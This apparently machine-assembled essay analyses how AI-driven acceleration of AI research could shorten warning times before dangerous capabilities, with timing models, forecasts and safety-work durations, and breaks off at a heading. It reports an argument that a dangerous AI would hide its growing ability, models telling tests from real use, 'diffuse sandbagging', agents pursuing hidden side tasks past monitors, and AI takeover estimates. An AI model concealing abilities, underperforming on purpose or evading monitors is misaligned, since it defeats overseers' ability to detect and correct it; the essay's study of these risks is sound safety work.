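Future warning times may be shorter than those of 2025 and 2026 because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. If better systems speed up this research, each step towards a danger level could take less time than the one before. Most technologies have improved at a steady percentage rate, so anyone who predicts that AI progress will speed up late needs a specific reason, and this feedback loop is the main one.

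The most detailed outside measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. METR was much less certain that the pace would keep rising.

### How the loop shortens each doubling

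Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a still more capable model. He sees the key question as whether this loop is strong enough to speed up over time even if computing power stays fixed.

The effect on warning time follows from a short formula. Suppose an ability now takes D months to double, and each later doubling takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took. Then n doublings take:

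time = D × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)

If q is 1, every doubling takes D months and the total is n × D. The table sets D to 3.6 months, the current doubling time of METR's time horizon, and n to seven. Seven doublings would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

| q | Time for seven doublings | Time for the seventh alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 34 months | 6.4 months |
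| 1 | 25 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.9 | 19 months | 1.9 months |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 4 weeks |
| 0.5 | 7 months | less than 2 days |

The last column matters more for safety work because, if a test gives its first credible sign at half the danger level, the warning time is the length of the final doubling. When q falls from 1 to 0.8, the total time shrinks by less than half, but the time for the final doubling shrinks by three quarters.

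In Ord's equation for growth, q equals 2^(1−r), so the hyperbola with r = 2 has a q of 0.5. Whenever q is below 1, the formula allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is 36 months for a q of 0.9 and 18 months for a q of 0.8. No real quantity will do this. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but they add that nobody knows at what point those frictions will take hold in AI research.

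### What pushes q up or down

Each doubling needs a certain amount of research, and a company gets a certain amount done per month. So:

q = h ÷ s

Here h is the amount of research needed for the next doubling divided by the amount needed for the last one, and s is the factor by which the company's research has sped up.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which makes h greater than 1. More AI labour raises s less than proportionally, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common simplification is to treat labour and computing power as equally important, in which case research speed grows with the square root of labour if computing power is fixed.

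Suppose each doubling of ability also doubles the useful research labour. Then s is √2, or 1.41. If the next doubling needs 1.25 times as much research as the last, q is 0.88 and progress speeds up, but if it needs 1.5 times as much, q is 1.06 and progress slows down. Whether there is a late rush therefore depends on a modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find, and that rate is hard to measure.

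Buying more chips also raises s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year and spending on it 2.5 times, so total computing power grows 3.75 times a year. Over 3.6 months it grows by nearly half, and adding this to the example lowers q from 1.06 to about 0.87. But faster research doesn't by itself speed up factories or construction. Once a doubling takes only a month, computing power grows by about 12% in that time, and q rises back to about 1. A loop that depends on new hardware therefore weakens somewhat as it gets faster, unless AI also speeds up chipmaking.

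Human judgment can also limit the speedup. If people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and this used to take a fifth of their time, then AI that did everything else instantly would make them only five times as fast. The limit rises if AI takes over part of this work and disappears if AI takes over all of it. Progress in automating this judgment could therefore suddenly accelerate research after a period in which better AI seemed to help less and less.

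### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models during the work.

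The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

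Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis identified this weakness in the index, pointing out that the size of the gaps between models depends partly on the curve the modeller picks.

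METR did not rely on the index alone. Most of the team judged that a doubled pace on well-specified tasks was likely, but METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need these figures to estimate h and s, so they can't work out q themselves.

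METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a figure that is a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one of them named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said that AI lets researchers test far more of the ideas they once skipped because the coding alone would have taken a day or more.

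For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff see "signs of life".

The public could easily have missed the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same pace. That conclusion is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. Anthropic had also said in a public document in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. METR used the private version of that document to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

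### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

A doubled pace may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast overall, mainly because of AI.
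2. Improvement comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
3. Better algorithms come from research labour and experiments, which she treats as equally important. If only labour has sped up, it must have done so by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
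4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need an ever larger boost just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the boost may have to be about 10 times.

Figures from Genewein and colleagues can be used to check the second step. Computing power grows 3.75 times a year and algorithms improve about 3 times, for a combined growth of about 11.25 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth, a factor of 127, into one year. Computing power would still grow only 3.75 times, so algorithms would have to improve 34 times, which equals 3.2 years of progress at their former rate. If algorithms were already improving 6 times a year, a higher estimate in the same report, they would need 2.7 years of progress at that rate. Cotra's range is reasonable, and perhaps slightly low.

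The third and fourth steps are weaker. The exponents in such models are assumptions, and squaring a number magnifies any error in it. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. She explains that it means each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and typing in each calendar day, not that each has a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Cotra notes that the figure closely matches the estimate by Anthropic's staff that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as fast. But that estimate comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had concluded in May that a more formal survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because earlier research had found such answers badly calibrated. Experiments haven't settled how much AI speeds people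 up either. METR's finding from early 2025 was that AI made software developers take 19% longer on their tasks. In February, METR (2026) believed that they had become faster since, but its new data were too weak to show by how much.

The researchers' speed-up can also be estimated from how much code they produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July analysis, METR (2026) calculated that if the code were as good as before and coding had taken up half of a researcher's time, the speed-up would be 8^0.5, or 2.83.

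Running Cotra's second and third steps forwards from 2.83, with the growth rates above, gives overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before, which is close to METR's estimate for all developers. But the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, and it uses figures from several months before METR's visit ended.

As AI improves, it should speed up researchers further, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The formula for shrinking doublings shows how this could happen. In the past twelve months, Anthropic made two years of progress at the old pace. If the next two years' worth took six months, the two after that three months, and so on, any amount of further progress would fit into a single year. But that result comes entirely from setting q at 0.5. If the pace stayed where it is now, the coming year would bring only another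 two years' worth of progress.

### The critics' best case

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew uncomfortable with that position. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from what a sensible company would do if AI made its researchers more productive. They would have more ideas to test, so the company would give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. He uses a model in which:

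software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Researchers would have to be about 5 to 7 times as productive to make algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast through labour alone. If computing power for experiments grew in proportion to labour, they would need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as productive. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the increase in computing power is included.

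If the company bought the extra computing power because of AI, then AI still caused the past year's acceleration. This is less helpful for predicting the next year, because a company can move chips from other uses into research only until it runs out of them, and then it has to wait for new ones. METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power, so outsiders can't tell how many more chips it could move. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the details of that analysis are redacted.

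Some of the acceleration may also come from a one-time change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to four measures of capability and tests how well each curve predicts data that was not used to fit it. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step. A new method of this kind can raise the pace of progress once, after which the pace stays constant at the higher level and q returns to 1.

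The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with METR's description of the work. A tenfold speed-up leaves researchers at most a tenth of their former working time for everything they still have to do themselves, which is little if AI cannot yet handle the most important parts of training alone. Cotra could answer that AI speeds up those parts too, by preparing the evidence people use to make decisions. Even so, a speed-up of 3 to 5 times fits the public evidence at least as well as a tenfold one.

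Another objection, from Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is not evidence about whether the result would be superintelligence. People who expect slow progress often grant that AI will automate AI research, but think it will then lack data from other fields, which it can get only by acting in the world. This need for real-world data could affect warning times for some dangers more than others. A model can practise hacking on computers all day, so faster AI research could shorten the warning for hacking considerably. Laboratory experiments in biology take as long as the cells do to grow, so faster AI research may shorten the warning less there.

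Critics and supporters disagree mainly about what q will be from now on. A faster pace shortens the warning even if q is 1 and nothing compounds. At 1.4 times the old pace, a stretch that used to take ten months takes about seven, and at 1.9 times it takes a little over five. The doubling time of 3.6 months already includes this acceleration, so applying it again would count it twice. Davidson similarly treats METR's findings as a strong reason to expect AI research to be fully automated sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Premise 2, that AI resembles projects with late gains, has better support than it did a year ago, but the new evidence supports a faster pace much more than it supports progress that keeps accelerating.

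### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

People argued about this loop long before anyone could measure it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long expected a gradual rise. He argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and that people will use the mediocre kind profitably. He therefore predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, which might be over before it had much effect on the economy.

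The blog Astral Codex Ten uses self-driving cars to illustrate the disagreement. On Christiano's view, AI should be able to drive cars long before it is superintelligent, and the resulting growth should add to a general sense that something big is happening. Yudkowsky replies that a few years' notice may be useless, since persuading governments to allow the cars on the road could take longer than that. He also expects a dangerous AI to hide its progress. If an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, its best plan is to stay quiet for a year. This second argument is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests, because the signs would be missing even though the AI's ability grew smoothly.

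Events have tested parts of this dispute. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano settled on 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one, and it concerns how fast AI learned mathematics, not how abruptly AI research accelerates.

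METR's assessment also supports Christiano's view that mediocre research AI will come before great research AI. AI sped up research at Anthropic while it was still unable to do the most important parts by itself.

Yudkowsky's worry about hidden abilities applies only if models can recognise a test. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 experiment on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that can do this could behave differently when people are checking on it, though the experiment does not show that any model hid an ability.

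Nobody has yet been able to test Christiano's prediction that world output will double over four years before it doubles within one. Output normally grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, whereas doubling in four requires growth of 19% a year. If AI research is fully automated in 2027 and output doubles within a year soon afterwards, the prediction will have failed because there was no time for a four-year doubling first. Even with AI research automated that early, the prediction could come true if the economy takes many years to absorb what AI can do.

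Progress without sudden jumps can still be too fast for people to respond to, as Christiano's current view illustrates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

### Forecasts of the final stretch

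Some observers took the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop. METR's findings have moved several forecasters towards the first view. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

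| Forecast | When it was made | When AI takes over AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa's model | February 2026 | 99% automated in about 2032 |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | at least a 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | before METR's assessment | just under a 30% chance by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | probably in 2027 |

Clark's forecast, in *Automating AI Research*, is for AI that could build its own successor with no human involved. Greenblatt gave his forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The forecasters use somewhat different definitions, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

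The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, gives the group's latest forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

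Lifland and colleagues' update relies heavily on METR's two main figures. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). Lifland and colleagues say this puts the real world five months ahead of their scenario. An error in METR's guess of 80% would therefore carry over into the forecast.

According to Tadepalli, the group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The group expects automated AI research during the same year, so its forecast implies a good chance that AI will go from automating AI research to matching top experts in less than 12 months. Tadepalli counts AI at that level as superintelligence, though AI far beyond every expert would presumably take somewhat longer.

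Kwa built a simpler version of the group's model, with only eight parameters, and it puts near-complete automation about five years later. He made it before METR's visit to Anthropic, so new data might well bring the date forward. The model forecasts only when automation arrives, so a sceptic has to add an assumption about what happens next.

Suppose that far superhuman AI is seven doublings beyond automated research, which is itself a guess. A sceptic who expects harder ideas and scarce chips to cancel out the extra AI labour would set q, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, at 1. Starting from today's doubling time of 3.6 months, the final stretch would then last 25 months. It would last 12 months if q were about 0.73, or if q stayed at 1 but the doubling time had fallen to about 1.7 months by the time the stretch began. With q at 0.73 and today's doubling time as the starting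 point, the last doubling would take 17 days.

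## How long alignment and evaluation work takes

The specific public warnings of 2025 and 2026 came two to five months before the corresponding announcements. Most safety work with known dates has taken longer. This supports the first half of premise 4, that safety work needs more time than remains once a danger is visible. The second half, that people cannot do most of the work beforehand, is more doubtful.

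### Dated examples

| Work | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human preferences | June 2017, first paper | January 2022, standard in a commercial service | 4½ years |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | September 2023, first description | May 2025, in use | 20 months |
| METR's much longer test tasks | by November 2025, under construction | November 2026, first results | at least 12 months |
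| METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | 14 August 2026, publication of the report | 20 October and 5 November 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Highest level of security for model weights | 2024, date of the estimate | not yet reached | about 5 years |

In training from human preferences, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced this version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The method reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. The 4½ years in the table overstate how long the work took, because for much of that time no language model was good enough to be a useful assistant,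 and safety researchers could do little but wait.

The ASL-3 protections are a better guide to response time. They combine tighter security with classifiers, which are separate models that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic took 20 months to prepare the protections, but its public warning came only three months before it switched them on. If it had started at the warning and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in October 2026, 17 months late. It could probably have worked faster in a hurry, since not all of the 20 months were spent on urgent work.

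The protections also had a gap from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The work took 31 months if counted to the end of that gap.

Evaluators have to keep up with the models they test. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR was still preparing longer tasks in June 2026 when it tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own.

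Another method had stopped working the previous winter. METR had been measuring how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks with AI and others without it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some programmers refused to take part, or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

Outside reviews take weeks or months. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the report's date. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered models up to 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July, slightly longer than METR's time horizon currently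 takes to double.

The longest estimate is for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND define five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. They thought reaching that level would take about five years and require government help. A developer that started when the report was published would finish around 2029, two years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research.

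Software repair shows how a response can fall behind even when everyone agrees on what to do. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because some reports were presumably recent and the ledger may not yet show every repair.

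### What more people and money can speed up

Some safety work goes faster with more staff, and some has to happen in order:

time needed = sequential part + (divisible part ÷ increase in staff)

Suppose a safeguard takes 20 months to build, and 8 of those months are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. Twice the staff would finish in 14 months and ten times the staff in about 9, but no amount of spending would bring the total below 8. If a warning leaves 5 months, at least 3 months of the sequential steps have to be finished before the warning comes.

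Searching records can be split up almost entirely and done in parallel. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August it found transcripts that the search had missed, including some from a fourth incident in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, so searching about 3,400 times as many transcripts took at most six weeks. But the January incident went unnoticed for seven months because nobody had looked in the right place, and more computing power would not have shortened that delay.

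Outside assessments can also run in parallel. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks.

Hiring more people speeds up test-building only up to a point. METR can have fifty people attempt fifty tasks at once, but each attempt still lasts as long as the task. Timing a person on a 12-hour task takes a day or two, while a 1,500-hour task takes about nine months. At the current pace, AI time horizons would grow more than fivefold in those nine months. METR can instead ask experts to estimate how long a task takes, as it already does for many tasks, but this makes the results less accurate.

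Alignment work often runs in a loop. Anthropic has described a procedure in which researchers audit a partly trained model with many methods at once, look for the cause of any misbehaviour, rewind the training and try again. If each round needs two weeks of retraining and one week of auditing, five rounds take 15 weeks. If more auditors shortened each audit to a day, five rounds would still take about 11 weeks, because each retraining has to wait for the previous audit.

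Nobody knows in advance how many rounds a model will need. Under Anthropic's procedure, if repeated attempts fail, researchers would change plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem feasible. Engineering work such as installing classifiers may take longer than planned, but a research problem may have no solution that anyone can find in time.

Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Making a treaty work takes far longer, usually many years according to *The scramble*, partly because each side wants hundreds of technical experts to inform the negotiations. The International Atomic Energy Agency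 took four years, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*. That is fast for diplomacy but slower than every completed project in the table except training from human preferences.

### Where alignment stands

Response time is harder to estimate because researchers do not yet have a method for aligning very capable models and would need to develop one, not just install it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim is right, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training.

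The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

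One of the main claims supporting Anthropic's argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned in all circumstances without anyone knowing. It also lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models get larger.

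The argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm stops working as models improve. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from models deployed in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". These ratings are ranks without a unit, so nobody can extrapolate from them to predict when the risk will reach a given level.

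The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because developers can correct a chatbot when users complain about its answers, but may not get a second attempt with a model that can evade correction.

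### Starting before the warning

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked when a given amount of work does the most good. Late work is better aimed because people can see the problem more clearly. Early work can set a field's direction while it is still easy to change, and it can build the field itself. Someone who spends a year training three researchers, each of whom then works for two years, produces six years of labour from one.

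That exchange takes time to produce benefits, so it was attractive in 2014, when most people in the field expected decades of notice. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, researchers who begin training today will barely have started. The shorter timetable also weakens the case for waiting, because today's models probably resemble the dangerous ones much more closely than the models of 2014 did.

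In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues for favouring work on dangers that may come soon, because only the people already at work can help with those, while a larger field will have had years to work on dangers that come late. He also expects each extra year of labour to add less when others have already done a lot.

Suppose the danger has a 30% chance of arriving in two years and a 70% chance of arriving in ten, and that the field will have done 1,000 person-years of work by the first date and 20,000 by the second. If the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total, one aimed at the early scenario is worth 0.3 ÷ 1,000 and one aimed at the late scenario is worth 0.7 ÷ 20,000. The person-year aimed at the early scenario is worth more than eight times as much, although that scenario is less than half as likely. This comparison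 only holds for work that people can finish in two years, since extra effort on a five-year security programme would do little for the early scenario.

The main objection to early work is that it may address the wrong systems. A team might spend years on safeguards for one kind of AI and then find that developers have switched to another. Training from human preferences is a partial answer, since researchers developed it on simulated robots and games and it later worked on language models. But people remember that method because it worked on later systems, and early safety ideas that didn't prove useful get much less attention.

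The risk of wasted effort varies with the task. Government expertise and secure buildings, like the laws against genetic discrimination, should be useful whatever form the technology takes. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that building the institutional capacity to govern AI will take years, so society cannot wait until the dangerous abilities exist. An audit method that depends on reading a model's written reasoning is more likely to be wasted, because a future model may not reason in words. It makes sense to start with slow work that does not depend on the technology's details and leave quick work that does until later.

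Some of the delay comes from companies not adopting known safety measures, rather than from research. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once thought that solving misalignment would require a brilliant new insight. He now thinks that about forty known measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. The essay also cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI, in which the top company, Anthropic, scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already used somewhere in the industry would score 59%.

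The writer runs a think tank that lobbies on AI and says readers should discount the argument accordingly, but the examples are hard to dismiss. More than a year after Anthropic published its classifier method, no ready-made version existed for other companies, so each had to rebuild it. The United States had not required companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although experts had recommended this for years. People could have done both jobs before any warning, so Premise 4 is too pessimistic about what is possible in advance, though it may fairly describe what companies and governments will actually do.

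### Leaving the work to AI

Many people at AI companies expect AI systems to do most of the safety research, late in the process. If AI made safety researchers ten times as fast, they could do in the final three months what would otherwise take 30, so even a very short final stretch might be enough time for the work.

Agents can already do some of the engineering. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, including some that would take people weeks. Claude has also done safety work by reviewing 9.2 million transcripts, which would have been impractical for human readers.

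AI labour mostly shortens the divisible part of a job. It can also shorten sequential steps that consist of thinking or programming, because a fast model finishes them sooner than a person would. It does much less for steps that involve waiting for a training run, construction or a vote. If the 8 sequential months in the earlier example consisted entirely of such waiting, the job would still take 8 months with unlimited AI labour.

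MacAskill and Moorhouse consider which problems people can leave to aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far smarter than humans and does what people intend. They suggest that if a century of technological progress happened in a decade, decision-makers would experience it like an ordinary century in which they were awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might help a great deal, but human brains and official schedules would still limit the pace of decisions.

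They conclude that a problem can wait if it arises after trustworthy superintelligence exists and nothing done before then closes off the good solutions. It cannot wait if it arrives sooner, if early decisions set precedents, or if the remedy takes a long time to work. Agreements to share power cannot wait because countries may sign one while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but a clear winner would have little reason to.

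Preventing the first dangerous models from escaping human control also belongs in the second group, because people need to solve that problem before they have an aligned superintelligence to consult. Weaker models could still help. A developer might use models it trusts to align slightly stronger ones, then use those to align the next generation.

It is hard to justify trusting the first model in that chain. Jurkovic and colleagues think today's models are low-risk mainly because they are weak. That reason will no longer apply to a model that can do alignment research without supervision. A misaligned model could deliberately do the research badly, and even an aligned one could make mistakes that its overseers miss.

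Alignment work is also harder to check than a mathematical proof or a hacking attempt, because no automatic test shows whether a new training method will keep a model honest once it has real power. Anthropic's report discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many pieces of work so that no single one looks suspicious. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe in the cases of misalignment it considers most plausible.

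Another AI can do the checking. METR gave agents a hidden second task alongside their assigned one and asked a different model to catch them. How often the checker caught them depended on the relative strength of the two models. A developer whose new model is far stronger than all its older ones may therefore have no checker that is both trusted and strong enough.

AI can still be used for safety research, but this suggests giving it the parts that people can check, such as searching transcripts or building test environments, and starting before the final months so that researchers learn which results they can rely on. Governments would still have to agree on what to do with the results. According to the essay on political will, AI will not by default speed up consensus the way it speeds up research.

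### Greenblatt's plans, by the time available

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the options by how much time people with power are willing to secure. He uses "lead time" to mean the time somebody gains by slowing development or using an advantage over rivals, which adds to whatever warning time is left. The last column of the table compares each plan with the durations given earlier.

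| Plan | Who buys the time | Time bought | What would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | governments, through a strong international agreement | about 10 years | everything, including the highest level of weight security |
| B | the US government | 1 to 3 years | a new set of long test tasks, and perhaps safeguards on the scale of ASL-3 |
| C | the leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | an outside review and several rounds of auditing and retraining |
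| D | a small team inside a company | hardly any | work that is nearly finished already |
| E | nobody | none | nothing new |

Under Plans C and D, Greenblatt expects developers to hand safety research over to AI systems they don't yet fully understand. He would put most effort into improving those two plans because he considers them more likely than international agreement. His estimates of the risk that AI takes over ranged from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* puts his estimate for Plan D, which is roughly today's world, at about 45% and reports that he has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%. These are one person's guesses, but he still sees nearly a one-in-five chance of AI takeover even with Plan A's ten years of careful work, so he does not think time alone solves the problem.

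Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has proposed a detailed version of Plan A, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040. The scenario needs an agreement by 2029, which would leave diplomats little time to negotiate.

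Under Plan B in AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the United States would build a lead of at least a year and then use it for automated alignment research. A country that has just worked hard to get ahead may be reluctant to give up its advantage, and Plan C has the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

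The lead may also be too short to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it can control and then pause for alignment research. CA23 expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead of its rivals at that point. Even with enough auditors to finish each audit in a day, that leaves time for only one full round of auditing and retraining.

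## How far ahead of the danger level safeguards must be triggered

A developer whose safeguards take nine months to build has to start at least nine months before its models become dangerous. It therefore needs a trigger, a measured level of ability at which it has promised in advance to act. The distance between the trigger and the danger level is the safety margin. At the current pace of progress, the trigger should be about a tenth of the danger level to leave nine months. Anthropic published a numerical margin in 2023 and dropped it a year later.

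### The margin formula

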